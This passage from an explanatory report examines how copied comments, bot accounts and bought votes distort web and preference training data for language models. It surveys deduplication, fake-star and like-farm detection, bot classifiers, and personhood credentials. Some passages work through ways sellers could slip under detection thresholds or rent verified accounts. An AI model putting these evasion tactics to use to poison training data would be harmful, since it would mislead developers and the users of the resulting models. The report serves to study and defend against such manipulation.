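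Rewritten copies may matter more as models improve. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured how training on each of 1,000 texts, and on its translation, would change a model. In weaker models, the changes depended mostly on surface features such as the language. As models became more capable, a text and its translation changed them in more similar ways. A capable model may therefore learn much the same thing from a paraphrased comment as from an exact copy.

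### When copying counts as approval

Some developers use the number of copies as a sign of quality. For FineWeb2, a corpus covering more than a thousand languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates across all the snapshots but recorded how many copies each document had. In most languages they looked at, their quality filters rejected documents that had never been repeated, and those repeated most, at higher rates than those in between.

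They therefore repeated some documents, a step they call rehydration. Documents from the group with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times in the training data, while those from groups with above-average rejection rates appear once. This generally improved the models. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) similarly gives European Portuguese documents with more copies a higher weight, but it caps the weight of very large groups of copies, which are likely to be spam or standard text.

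Under such a rule, a copy works much like an upvote. Someone could move a page from the "never repeated" group into a favoured one by posting it at several addresses, and the cap would stop them only if they made too many copies. Neither project reports that anyone has tried this. Both work with whole web pages, so copying a single comment would have little effect.

### The same comment in another thread

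A bot often posts its copy in a different thread from the original. If a developer saves each thread as one document, the copy is a small part of an otherwise new document. Two 2,000-word threads that share a 20-word comment have 16 shingles in common out of 3,976, so s is 0.004 and MinHash has practically no chance of matching them. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of methods that compare whole documents.

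Some methods search for repeated passages inside documents instead. Lee and colleagues counted only passages of at least 50 tokens, to avoid deleting common phrases. Their method would therefore miss identical copies of a 20-word comment. In one of their datasets, made up of single sentences from news text, 90% of the documents were too short to match.

Deduplication can also miss copied replies in preference data. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a set of tools for preparing training data, hashes the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together, so a reply copied under a new prompt gives a different hash. Because Wang and colleagues built each WorldPM pair from replies to a single post, a joke that a bot pasted into thirty threads could be the preferred answer in thirty pairs.

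Researchers have rarely looked for duplicates across threads in vote-based preference data, but they did so for the r/WritingPrompts stories. Stories are much longer than most comments, so they are easier to match.

It isn't clear that a developer should delete every copy from preference data. If readers of the second thread sincerely preferred the copied joke to the other replies, their votes are still evidence of what they like. But the copies could give one person's wording far too much influence. A developer could limit this by allowing each text, including its near-copies, to appear in only a few pairs across the dataset.

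### Which copy and which score to keep

For pretraining, it makes little difference which of two near-identical comments remains, so FineWeb's random choice is good enough. The choice matters more in preference data because each copy has its own author, thread and score.

Suppose the original comment has a score of 40, and a bot's copy in another thread has 90, partly because its operator bought votes. Keeping the version with the higher score would reward the operator. Adding the scores would give 130, which includes the bought votes and may count some readers twice. Averaging them would give 65, which doesn't reflect the voting in either thread.

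The natural rule is to keep the earliest version with its own score, since a copy can't be older than its original. Developers who build pairs from posting times, as in SHP and *ComPO*, already have the dates they need. But if the original is missing because its author deleted it or it came from a site or subreddit the developer didn't collect, the developer would mistake the oldest copy in the dataset for it.

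Web corpora often don't record when a text was written. FineWeb gives the date Common Crawl visited the page, which may be years later. Its first round of deduplication started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, so it tended to keep later copies over earlier ones.

For computer code, keeping the newest version may be better. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026), a study of repetition in code, found that keeping the newest file in each group of near-duplicates preserved the current version of 94% of files. An older file may still contain a bug that the programmer has since fixed. A forum comment usually has no such history of corrections, and the later version is more likely to be someone else's copy.

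*UltraData-Code* uses GitHub stars, an approval signal, to help choose which near-duplicate files to keep. It sorts the files in each group by their project's stars, then by the project's age and two further criteria, and keeps the top half. In a group of two, it keeps only the file from the project with more stars. Someone who copied another programmer's file into a new project and bought enough stars could therefore replace the original in the training data. In larger groups, it keeps several copies, so deduplication doesn't even ensure that a text appears only once.

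Deleting the copy repairs some of the damage to preference pairs. In the earlier YouTube example, it would remove the result that cancelled out viewers' preference for the original comment.

Deleting a copied reply does not restore the votes that other replies lost to it. If a copied joke spent a day at the top of a thread, fewer people saw the honest replies below it. One of those replies might have scored 25 but stopped at 10, behind another with 12. After the developer deletes the joke, the scores are still 10 and 12, and the pair made from those two replies still has the wrong label. Adding the copy's votes to the original joke wouldn't help, because the original may be in another thread and the voters never compared it with these replies.

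### Honest duplicates and new text

Many people write the same thing without copying each other. Thousands of users have thanked someone in the same few words, and others repeat a well-known quotation or joke. *Extracting actionable information from microtexts* (2020), a study of short social media posts, found that most near-duplicate tweets came from people using the same quotation, sending the same message or sharing the same news article. Exact hashing would remove almost all of the thousands of mushroom emojis that Graham and Carlon collected, whether people or scripts had posted them.

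Removing repeated text may be harmless in pretraining, where a model needs few examples of "thanks, that worked", but in preference data repetition can be real evidence. If ten knife owners independently recommend the same knife for the same reason, clustering by meaning might remove nine of the recommendations, just as it might remove a bot's nine rewrites of one advertisement. The clustering that Na and colleagues used on YouTube also flagged many innocent comments.

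Removing duplicates would miss a comment newly written by a language model, because the comment has no original to match. Replies from a service such as ReplyGuy may share only a product's name, so exact hashing and MinHash would keep them all, as if different people had written them.

Comparing texts by meaning might find some reworded duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour in meaning, in samples of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, close neighbours became much more common than the trend in smaller samples had predicted. This happened in a fully machine-written corpus at about a tenth of the size it did in ordinary web text, so machine-written text seems to repeat its ideas sooner. But this is a property of a large collection, so a developer can't use it to tell whether a particular comment came from a bot or from a person with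 a common opinion.

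## Can false votes be detected?

When someone buys votes for an original comment, the evidence is in the record of who voted, for what and when, since the comment contains no copied text for a developer to remove. Most sites keep their voting records private, but GitHub shows who gave each star and when, and a public archive called GHArchive stores these events.

### Two signs of a bought star

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) used the archive to search 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for false ones. Sellers asked $0.10 to $2 a star, usually in batches of 50 or 100, and often promised delivery within hours or days. Other false stars came from groups whose members star one another's projects, or from companies that offered gifts for stars.

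Hao He and colleagues argue that, however well a seller disguises the accounts, they must be either new ones that the seller throws away or older ones that have to act together to meet a deadline. Their program, StarScout, looks for a sign of each.

An account matches the low-activity signature if it has starred one project and done at most one other thing on GitHub, in the same project on the same day. A newcomer who signs up, stars a friend's project and loses interest would also match, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless a project has at least 50 suspected stars. The threshold is 50 because sellers often set that as their minimum order.

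The lockstep signature is an exact test for lockstep behaviour, with four settings: a number of accounts n, a number of projects m, a share ρ (the Greek letter rho) and a length of time Δt. A group matches if:

- it contains at least n accounts and m projects;
- each project has stars from at least ρ × n of the accounts;
- for each project, those stars fall within a window no longer than Δt.

If n = 3, m = 3, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days, each project needs stars from at least two of the three accounts, since half of three is 1.5.

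| Account | Project x | Project y | Project z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | March 1 | April 10 | – |
| b | March 12 | – | June 3 |
| c | – | April 20 | June 12 |

Each project has two stars no more than 11 days apart, so the group matches, even though no account starred all three projects and the windows are in different months. If account c had waited until July 20 to star project z, the two stars there would be 47 days apart. Only two projects would then meet the condition, and the group would no longer match.

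StarScout's settings are n = 50, m = 10, ρ = 0.5 and Δt = 30 days. Twenty-five strangers may well star the same popular project in one month, but they are unlikely to belong to a group of 50 that does this for ten projects. Innocent users can also match these settings, as 50 students would if their teacher told them to star ten course projects.

### How the search works

A program can't test every possible group, because there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 accounts from just 1,000. StarScout uses a shortcut called CopyCatch, which Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, developed to find false likes on Facebook pages. Their large-scale version works like this:

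1. Pick a random like, which gives one page and one time.
2. Find the accounts that liked that page at around that time.
3. Look for other pages that many of these accounts also liked at around the same time as each other, and add the most common ones until there are m pages.
4. Move the time window for each page to the average time of those likes.
5. Keep every account that matches enough of the pages, and repeat from step 3 with the new set of accounts.

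In the three-account example, a search that starts with a's star on project x first finds b. It then follows the other stars from a and b to projects y and z, and the stars on those projects lead to c.

StarScout starts from a project instead of a single like. Its ρ is the share of the accounts that must have starred each project, whereas on Facebook ρ is the share of the pages that each account must have liked.

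A search from one starting point can easily miss a group, so Beutel and colleagues ran their search 20 times on 3.3 billion Facebook likes, with 1,000 random starting points each time. In each run after the eleventh, on average only 13% of the accounts caught were new. They also planted 20 artificial attacks in a simulated network. One run found nearly all of the accounts in large attacks and flagged no innocent ones, but it had trouble with attacks that only just met the definition.

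Even a perfect search would leave a seller some room. Suppose Facebook treated 20 accounts as suspicious if they all liked the same five pages, each within a week. (The real limits are secret.) A seller with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could use every account on four pages, but only 19 accounts on each of the other 96:

4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 likes

Without the limit, the seller could have delivered 100,000. After this, each page could gain at most 19 likes a week.

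The calculation assumes that the seller fills one order after another. A more careful seller could divide the accounts into 25 teams of 40 and give each team four pages. Every customer would then get 40 likes, and no account would like more than four pages. Forty likes would be too few for a customer who wanted thousands, but 40 upvotes would be more than enough to reverse most preference labels. The seller would need new accounts for the next hundred customers.

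### What StarScout found

StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars on 26,254 projects. It identified 4.93 million of them by the lockstep signature. Some of these projects had probably not bought any stars. Many popular projects had a small proportion of suspected fake stars, and He and colleagues think sellers' accounts star well-known projects to look normal.

They therefore applied a second filter. It kept only projects with at least one month in which suspected stars numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's total. Suspected stars also had to exceed 10% of all the stars the project had ever received. This left 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars (about 1.2% of all stars in the period). The activity surged in 2024 and peaked in July, when the filter flagged 16.66% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month.

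To see how much StarScout missed, the researchers used a malware campaign that a security company had already exposed. StarScout found 688 of the campaign's 847 projects (81%) and 11,903 of its 15,672 accounts (76%).

The number of projects StarScout wrongly flagged is harder to measure, because nobody outside the trade in fake stars knows which stars were bought. The researchers instead checked how many of the flagged projects and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025.

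| No longer on GitHub | Random sample | Flagged, before second filter | Flagged, after second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Accounts | 4% | 19% | 57% |

The second filter clearly helped. But GitHub also removes projects for spreading malware or breaking copyright, and many of the deleted projects had names that promised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence that StarScout finds bad projects, but weaker evidence that it correctly identifies individual false stars. The figure for accounts is less affected by this, but 43% of the flagged accounts were still on GitHub. Some may belong to innocent people, and others may be false accounts that GitHub has missed.

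He and colleagues point out that even if StarScout were right about 99% of the projects it flagged, it would wrongly accuse about 180. They say its results alone don't justify punishing anyone, and that doing so would usually require private evidence such as IP addresses. A developer choosing training data can accept more mistakes, since wrongly leaving out a project does its owner little harm.

### Too few stars to notice

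Both the archive and StarScout's code are public, so a developer who filters code by stars could subtract suspected fake stars first. This would work against large campaigns but do little to protect a low threshold, such as the five stars tested for SantaCoder, because StarScout ignores anything below 50. One seller on the researchers' list accepted orders of 20 stars at $0.12 each, so a project could pass that threshold for $2.40.

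Most of the flagged projects would never reach a training set, since 84% were active for less than ten days. The longer-lived projects are more of a concern. In a sample of 299, 31% were spam or phishing, 20% were tutorials or demonstrations and 15% were AI projects. A developer might well want the tutorials, and a bought star could help one outrank a near-duplicate when *UltraData-Code* selects which copies to keep.

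Fake stars attract few real ones. He et al. compared the stars each project gained in a month with those it gained in earlier months. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but the association then turned slightly negative. A 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% and 0.15% more real stars in those two months, and the association stayed positive afterward.

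The researchers don't claim that buying stars caused the later decline. For example, an inexperienced owner may both buy stars and neglect the project. But the result suggests that herding adds little to a bought star count, so most of the damage to a dataset would come from the bought stars.

### What Facebook and Google could see

Platforms can check a suspicious group against private records. In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly selected groups that CopyCatch had caught, and found deceit in all of them. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had produced the likes in 13, and the other four involved stolen login details, malware or tricks played on users. Many of these false votes must have come from the accounts of real people with ordinary histories. Facebook removed some of each account's likes from the past month and stopped it from liking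 pages for the next month.

Google took a different approach on YouTube. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) describes LEAS, a program that starts from accounts already known to be abusive and looks for others working with them. It links two accounts if they commented on the same video in the past 30 days, and strengthens the link for each additional video they both commented on. It then searches the accounts around a known abusive account and picks out a group whose members have many links to each other and few to other accounts.

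On August 3, 2015, LEAS started from 955 known spammers and found about 24,000 more accounts. More than one starting point led to 8,500 of them, and reviewers who checked 36 of these judged them all to be fake. The other 15,500 were harder to judge. Reviewers checked 100 of these and judged 98 to be fake, but all 100 came from tightly connected groups, so the 98% doesn't apply to accounts in looser groups, which may have included more innocent people.

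LEAS can use evidence that CopyCatch doesn't, but it needs at least one known member of a group to start from. The study covers comments, not likes, but many of the comments were short compliments such as "very cool" and "nice", which a developer might well read as signs of approval. Among the 36 accounts, the most common age was between six months and a year and a half, and the oldest account was more than six years old.

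### Likes that arrive slowly

Sellers can also adapt to detection. For *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues created 13 empty Facebook pages in March 2014 and used each page's description to ask people not to like it. They ordered likes for eight of the pages from four "like farms", businesses that sell likes, and advertised the other five through Facebook. The farms failed to deliver two of the orders, and the other six produced 4,453 likes.

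Three farms delivered likes in bursts, often within two hours. The fourth, BoostLikes, added likes steadily over 15 days, so the page it promoted grew much like the advertised ones. Its accounts also had more friends. They had typically liked 63 pages, compared with 34 for ordinary users and more than 1,200 for accounts from the other farms. A month later, Facebook had closed one of BoostLikes' 621 accounts.

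The researchers then tested a program that sorts accounts into two groups by the pages they like. The table shows what share of the accounts in the suspicious group came from the farm.

| Order | Price for 1,000 likes | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SocialFormula, worldwide | $14.99 | 90% |
| SocialFormula, US | $69.99 | 86% |
| AuthenticLikes, worldwide | $49.95 | 89% |
| AuthenticLikes, US | $59.95 | 98% |
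| MammothSocials, US | $95.00 | 90% |
| BoostLikes, US | $190.00 | 47% |

For BoostLikes, the program put 588 of 606 ordinary users in the suspicious group, so it practically failed to separate them from the farm's accounts. Ikram and colleagues think it failed because the farm's accounts also liked popular pages, such as the one for *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

They present the result as a weakness of CopyCatch, but their program didn't use the times of the likes, which CopyCatch depends on. Slow delivery also isn't always enough to escape a search that uses timing. StarScout's window is 30 days, so an order spread over 15 would fit inside it. BoostLikes may have been protected more by how few pages each account liked, which makes it harder to find the same accounts working together for many customers.

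The accounts' posts were a more reliable way to identify them. Farm accounts wrote shorter posts and shared more of other people's material. A classifier trained on such features found 93% of the farm accounts, and at least 99% of the accounts it flagged were farm accounts. But the researchers collected those posts in 2015, and a farm could now use a language model to write better ones.

### A total without names

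A developer can't run any of these searches on Reddit votes because Reddit, like most forums, doesn't name the voters. A comment's score of 12 may come from its author and eleven strangers, or from its author and eleven accounts that also voted together on nine other comments that week, and the public data is the same in both cases. He and colleagues say they could not have done their study without GitHub's openness, which they describe as uncommon among platforms.

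Dataset builders therefore have to rely on Reddit to find and cancel false votes before they copy the scores. Reddit says it revokes nearly two million votes a day, but a comment's public score doesn't show how many votes Reddit has removed from it.

Outsiders can still investigate the accounts that write comments, since their names are public. A developer could look for groups of accounts that repeatedly comment in the same threads within minutes of each other, much as LEAS does. But accounts that only vote never appear in comment data, and a bot's comment may have earned genuine votes. Finding bot commenters therefore helps with removing their text but is an unreliable way to find false votes.

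Changes in a score over time are closer to direct evidence. A program that checks a post every few minutes could detect a sudden jump, and the bursts from three of the four like farms would have been visible in the totals alone. But the steady likes from BoostLikes would not have stood out, and a sudden jump can also mean that someone has shared a link to the post elsewhere. Most Reddit datasets contain only one score per comment, so a developer would have to collect the earlier scores while people were still voting.

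### Judging an account from outside

*Karma Chameleons* (Floam, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Nevada, Reno, tested how well an outsider can recognise Reddit bots from their account details. Volunteer bot hunters supplied a list of 4,844 suspected bots. Floam then collected accounts that probably belonged to people. These came from Reddit's staff, public figures who had answered users' questions, and small subreddits about places, universities and hobbies.

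Floam used simple features of each account: its creation date, karma, number of posts, number of comments, and ratio of posts to comments. For each group of people, it trained a decision tree on equal numbers of bots and humans. The tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about these features.

| Source of the human accounts | Accounts in the test | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and public figures | 34 | 85% |
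| Local subreddits | 74 | 88% |
| University subreddits | 88 | 80% |
| Hobby subreddits | 96 | 89% |
| All of these | 292 | 80% |
| All except staff and public figures | 258 | 78% |

The last row, which excludes public figures, is probably the best guide to ordinary Reddit users. Public figures were easy to recognise because they get an unusual amount of comment karma for answering questions. Without them, the tree caught 71% of the suspected bots and wrongly flagged 15% of the people. If only 1% of accounts were bots, about 95% of the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

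Even these results may overstate how well the tree detects bots. Bot hunters look at an account's age and its ratio of posts to comments when they decide whom to suspect, so the tree may have learned their rules, including any mistakes in them. It would also have trouble with the farmed accounts that marketers buy for their age and karma.

Removing the busiest accounts wouldn't work either. AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, has posted more than 600 million comments, according to Sun and colleagues.

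### Newer detectors

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) reports a much more optimistic result for account details, based on 2,432 hand-labelled Twitter accounts. A classifier using features such as account age, followers and profile settings gave a randomly chosen bot a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen human 97.7% of the time. A classifier using the text of the profile and one post did so 83.0% of the time.

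But 46% of the human accounts had Twitter's verified badge, compared with about 1% of the bots, and the human accounts gained an average of 741 followers a day. Many of these accounts evidently belonged to celebrities or organisations. A bot is much easier to tell from a celebrity than from an ordinary user with a few dozen followers, and Reddit's voters are mostly ordinary users.

Katyal also tested what would happen if operators disguised their text. Removing links, hashtags and capital letters from the bots' posts lowered the text classifier's figure from 84.2% to 78.5% and left the other classifier's essentially unchanged. An operator can rewrite a post in seconds but can't change the date an account was created. Katyal accepts that "sleeper" accounts, which operators build up over a long time, would defeat the age features.

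Asking a language model to judge the accounts has worked less well. *MAG-Bot* (2026) reports that a single model, given an account's profile and up to 20 recent tweets, correctly classified 56 of 100 accounts. The published error rates imply that 73 of the 100 were bots, so calling every account a bot would have been more accurate. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that were given a few examples. The models classified 67%, 81% and 69% of the accounts correctly in three older collections, but they found fewer than half of the bots in the collection where they did best.

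Specially trained detectors score much higher. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which uses both what an account writes and how it behaves, was 98.5% and 97.5% accurate on two collections of bots that use language models, after training on other accounts from the same collection. A dataset builder would face operators whose bots were not in anyone's training data, and none of these scores measures how many false votes a detector would find.

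### Waiting for the platform to act

An outsider can also watch which accounts the platform removes. Floam first checked the 4,844 suspected bots in February 2025, when 3,048 were still active. That number fell to 1,850 after 30 days and 1,771 after 60. By then Reddit had removed or hidden about 63% of the 4,844 accounts, unless some of the owners had deleted theirs.

This supports the bot hunters' judgment, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the hunters also report accounts to Reddit. Unlike He and colleagues on GitHub, Floam didn't track a comparison group of ordinary accounts. Reddit also suspends people for breaking other rules.

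A dataset builder can easily repeat the check if the data includes account names. Most of the removals in Floam's study had happened by the thirtieth day, so a developer who waited a month before using new comments could drop many of the bots' comments. The check wouldn't identify the posts those accounts had voted for, and 37% of the suspected bots were still active after two months.

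## Can provenance records and proof of personhood help?

Detection programs guess from a pattern of behaviour who was behind it. A provenance record made at the time would reduce the guesswork. Such a record can show when somebody copied a dataset, whether a person runs an account, or where a single text came from.

### Two snapshots of one thread

Reddit removes false votes from the public tally only after counting them, as PPC Land describes, so the score in a dataset depends on when somebody copied it.

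Suppose someone asks on Reddit which bicycle pump to buy. Reply A gets a net score of 14 from honest readers. Reply B would have got 9, but the seller of the pump it recommends buys 8 upvotes for it, and its higher position on the page brings in 3 more genuine ones. On Friday, Reddit cancels the 8 bought votes.

| Date of copy | Reply A | Reply B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 14 | 20 | B preferred |
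| Saturday | 14 | 12 | A preferred |

Two developers could apply the same rule to the same thread and train on opposite labels. The later copy is better, but it still includes the 3 extra genuine votes. If reply A had scored 11, reply B would still win on Saturday by 12 to 11, but without the campaign it would have lost 11 to 9.

A dataset's description should therefore include the date the threads were copied and their age on that date. Copying each thread twice, some weeks apart, would be better. A sharp fall in a score between the two copies suggests that Reddit cancelled votes, though honest downvotes can have the same effect.

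The description should also explain what the builders did about accounts that Reddit has since closed. If they removed those accounts' comments, and reply B came from one of them, the pair and its label would disappear too. But people also delete their own accounts, and an outsider can't always tell those accounts from banned ones, so removing every missing account's comments would lose some from honest users.

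### Name tags for bots

Reddit announced its [App] label for permitted bots on March 25, 2026, in a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to PPC Land, Reddit also used the post to promise human verification for accounts that behave suspiciously and better tools for reporting bots.

Steve Huffman, quoted by Social Media Today, told users that anyone who sees the label knows they are dealing with a machine. A missing label is much weaker evidence that an account is human, because someone running a vote-selling bot has no reason to register it.

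Verification is meant for those unregistered bots. Reddit looks for signs of automation, such as how fast an account posts, and then asks for evidence that a human runs it. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit saying that this will be rare and is not "sitewide human verification". According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, the checks began with Face ID and passkeys, and Reddit may restrict an account that fails. Reddit reluctantly accepts government ID where countries such as the UK and Australia require it.

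A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone or computer, which the owner unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a code. Reddit says it proves only that "a human probably did something". It doesn't show whether the same person has already passed the check for another account. One person with one phone could pass it for thirty accounts, then use them to cast thirty votes for the same comment.

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the University of Zurich's secret AI accounts would have passed a personhood check, since each had a researcher behind it. That is probably right, but the article is wrong that nobody caught the accounts, because Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the 34. An account that only votes may be even less likely to face a check, because Reddit can't flag it for posting speed and would have to notice something odd in its votes.

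### One credential per person

To limit votes, a site has to count people, which a passkey can't do. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential that could. It would work in four steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who has not had a credential from it before. The check depends on something software can't do, such as having appeared in person to get a passport.
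2. The person's device stores the credential. When a site asks for it, the device sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the site that the credential is valid without revealing which credential it is.
3. The device also gives the site a pseudonym. The same credential always produces the same pseudonym on one site and a different one on every other site.
4. The site sets a limit, such as one voting account per pseudonym.

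Reddit could then recognise a second sign-up by the same person without learning who they are. It couldn't match their Reddit votes to their YouTube likes, even with the issuer's help.

Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single authority can shut someone out. This loosens the limit. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, a proposal for websites that admit only visitors a person vouches for, gives the general rule. If a site accepts m issuers, and issuer i allows each person kᵢ identities in a given period, then:

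identities per person ≤ k₁ + k₂ + … + kₘ

If three issuers each gave a person one identity, that person could cast three votes on a comment. Five such people could turn a tie into the 15-point lead that Kim and colleagues required for their crisis replies.

The rule also assumes that every issuer is honest and that nobody can enrol twice with the same one. Europe's new identity wallets don't yet prevent people from enrolling twice. EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a wallet with an identity record unique within that state. But under the current design, Porcelli explains, a user can delete a pseudonym and get another, which resets the count. Porcelli adds that comments and votes need a lasting pseudonym for each site, so that the site can refuse someone who misbehaves, and that these lasting pseudonyms are not ready to deploy.

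The best-known working system is World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its Orb, a metal sphere, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they have not enrolled before World issues them a World ID. World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and, by its own count, has now verified about 18 million people. It raised $52 million in July 2026 to expand on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World opened its Zoom service to all of Zoom's business customers in October. People in more than 150 countries can download the app, but full proof of being human still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*).

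Reddit had 121 million daily users at the start of 2026. Even if everyone verified by World used Reddit every day, they would make up only about 15% of those users. In March, Reddit was still considering World ID for its checks, though Novaknown listed it in November as one of the methods a flagged account can use.

### What a verified person can still do

A credential shows that a person is behind an account, but that person can sell votes, paste in a chatbot's answer or hand the account to someone else. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI systems, to appear wherever a site sets no limit. The workers who sold Reddit upvotes for about 7 cents in 2016 were real people who would have qualified for a credential.

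Something similar has already happened on Idena, a blockchain network that paid its verified members. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles that software couldn't solve at the time. Since everyone took the test at once, hardly anyone could pass it for more than two accounts. Idena also locked up a fifth of each member's earnings. A seller could still withdraw that money after handing over an account, and the withdrawal cancelled the account's verified status, so buying an account outright was risky.

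*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that "puppeteers" got around this by paying people to keep passing the test and hand over control of their accounts. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per test. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least about 40% of the accounts. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. The 40% figure doesn't apply to Reddit, which doesn't pay people for being verified, but vote buyers could pay them instead.

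Repeated face checks would make it harder to lend a credential. *BioBind* (2026) describes draft specifications from World in which a secure server compares the user's face with an earlier image and signs the result. A second specification ties that result to the credential and to the website's request. Someone who bought only the login details would fail the check, but a buyer could still pay the original owner to show their face whenever it was needed.

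Supporters reply that credentials don't need to stop every sale. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging such systems by what an attacker pays for each additional identity. Ideally, the first identity is free and any more are impossible to get. Reddit is currently far from that ideal. Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale in November 2026 for about 9 cents and upvotes for 2 cents.

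A rented credential would cost much more. Porcelli cites research on a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median of $25. At $25 per credential, a vote seller would have to cast 1,250 votes with each one to bring the cost down to 2 cents a vote. Twenty credentials that each cast 1,250 votes for the same customers would be easy to find by searching for lockstep behaviour, and Reddit could also cap each person's daily votes. Once Reddit caught a seller, the owners of its rented credentials couldn't simply open new accounts. The $25 median covers several kinds of task, so this is only a rough illustration of how personhood checks and detection could support each other.

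The protection is much weaker where a few votes are enough. Two friends with valid credentials can lift a new comment to the score of 3 that *Dolma* required. A daily cap wouldn't stop a moderate-sized operation from doing this at scale. Forty rented accounts, each limited to 20 votes a day, could put four votes on each of 200 comments daily. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that these systems control who gets in but do less to limit how much influence someone gathers afterwards.

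### The cost to honest users

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Porcelli's scheme would exclude anyone without an EU identity record or a suitable device. It would also let a government cut off a resident's supply of proofs by revoking the record. Some sites already turn honest people away. Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* quotes a complaint from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that people who use private windows or VPNs run into blocked pages and endless puzzles.

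Privacy depends partly on trust. Adler and colleagues warn that people may keep quiet because they fear being linked to their real identity, even if this is mathematically impossible. The mathematics also doesn't hide a visitor's network address, which a site can still recognise.

If a developer counted only verified votes, the reward model would learn the tastes of people able and willing to verify themselves. Readers of r/SuicideWatch, for instance, might well prefer not to scan their eyes before upvoting a kind reply. A site could avoid excluding them by letting everyone vote and storing separate totals for verified and unverified accounts. The developer could then compare the totals and decide how much to trust each.

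### Signatures and watermarks

A provenance record can also be attached to the content itself. Some cameras and phone apps sign a photo when they take it, so anyone can later check whether the file has changed. Adler and colleagues mention this as useful evidence for images. It works because the device that signs the photo also captured it.

A signature on plain text shows who signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not who thought of the words. A person can type out a chatbot's answer and sign it, and the signature will be valid. Pasting signed text into a comment box would normally remove the signature, and a missing signature would mean little because honest commenters don't sign their comments either. Signed dates could still help with copied comments, since they would show which account posted the text first.

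A watermark comes from the language model itself. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves, with a new split for each word, and the model leans towards the favoured half. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will use favoured words about half the time. A detector with the key counts them and calculates how far the count is above chance:

z = (favoured words − n/2) / (√n / 2)

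Here n is the number of words, and z is the distance from chance in standard deviations. Suppose the watermarked model picks a favoured word 65% of the time. In a 400-word text it would use about 260, which gives z = (260 − 200) / 10 = 6. A human would practically never reach that score by chance. In a 25-word comment the model would use about 16, which gives z = 1.4. About 11% of human comments of that length would contain at least 16 favoured words by chance.

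Most forum comments are short. Fewer than a quarter of those that La Cava and colleagues collected from Reddit had at least 250 tokens. A watermark also works only if the model's operator keeps it in place. Adler and colleagues note that anyone who runs certain open models can delete the watermarking step from the code. Even someone using a watermarked service could ask a second model to reword the answer. A watermark or signature on a comment would reveal nothing about the accounts that voted for it.

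### Who has the records

Reddit can see which account cast each vote, which votes it later cancelled and which accounts it closed. It sells access to its text (Google pays a reported $60 million a year) and has tried to stop companies from taking the text without paying. It sued Anthropic in June 2025 and sued Perplexity and three other companies that October, accusing them of scraping (copying pages automatically).

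Outside access is shrinking quickly. RSS feeds, which let a program follow new posts, were one of the simplest ways to watch Reddit. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the company's notice that it would end the feeds on November 13, 2026, because scrapers were abusing them. According to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026), Reddit told users, "There is no replacement". Downes (2026) wrote on November 13, in *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS*, that the shutdown was under way.

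Reddit plans to restrict its API next, the interface through which outside programs request posts and comments. It planned to stop taking new applications on October 31. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes a staff post saying that unregistered apps will start losing access on January 12, 2027, and that the remaining public access will end in March. Reddit wants developers to move their apps to its own platform.

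Downes doubts that scraping is the real reason, because logged-in users see better-targeted ads and bring in more than 80% of Reddit's revenue. Huffman has given both reasons, along with a better experience for users. Whatever the motive, outsiders will find it harder to copy a thread twice, watch a score change or check whether an account still exists. Reddit has also let users hide their posting history, and moderators noticed bot farms using this to avoid inspection.

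### What a licensed dataset would need

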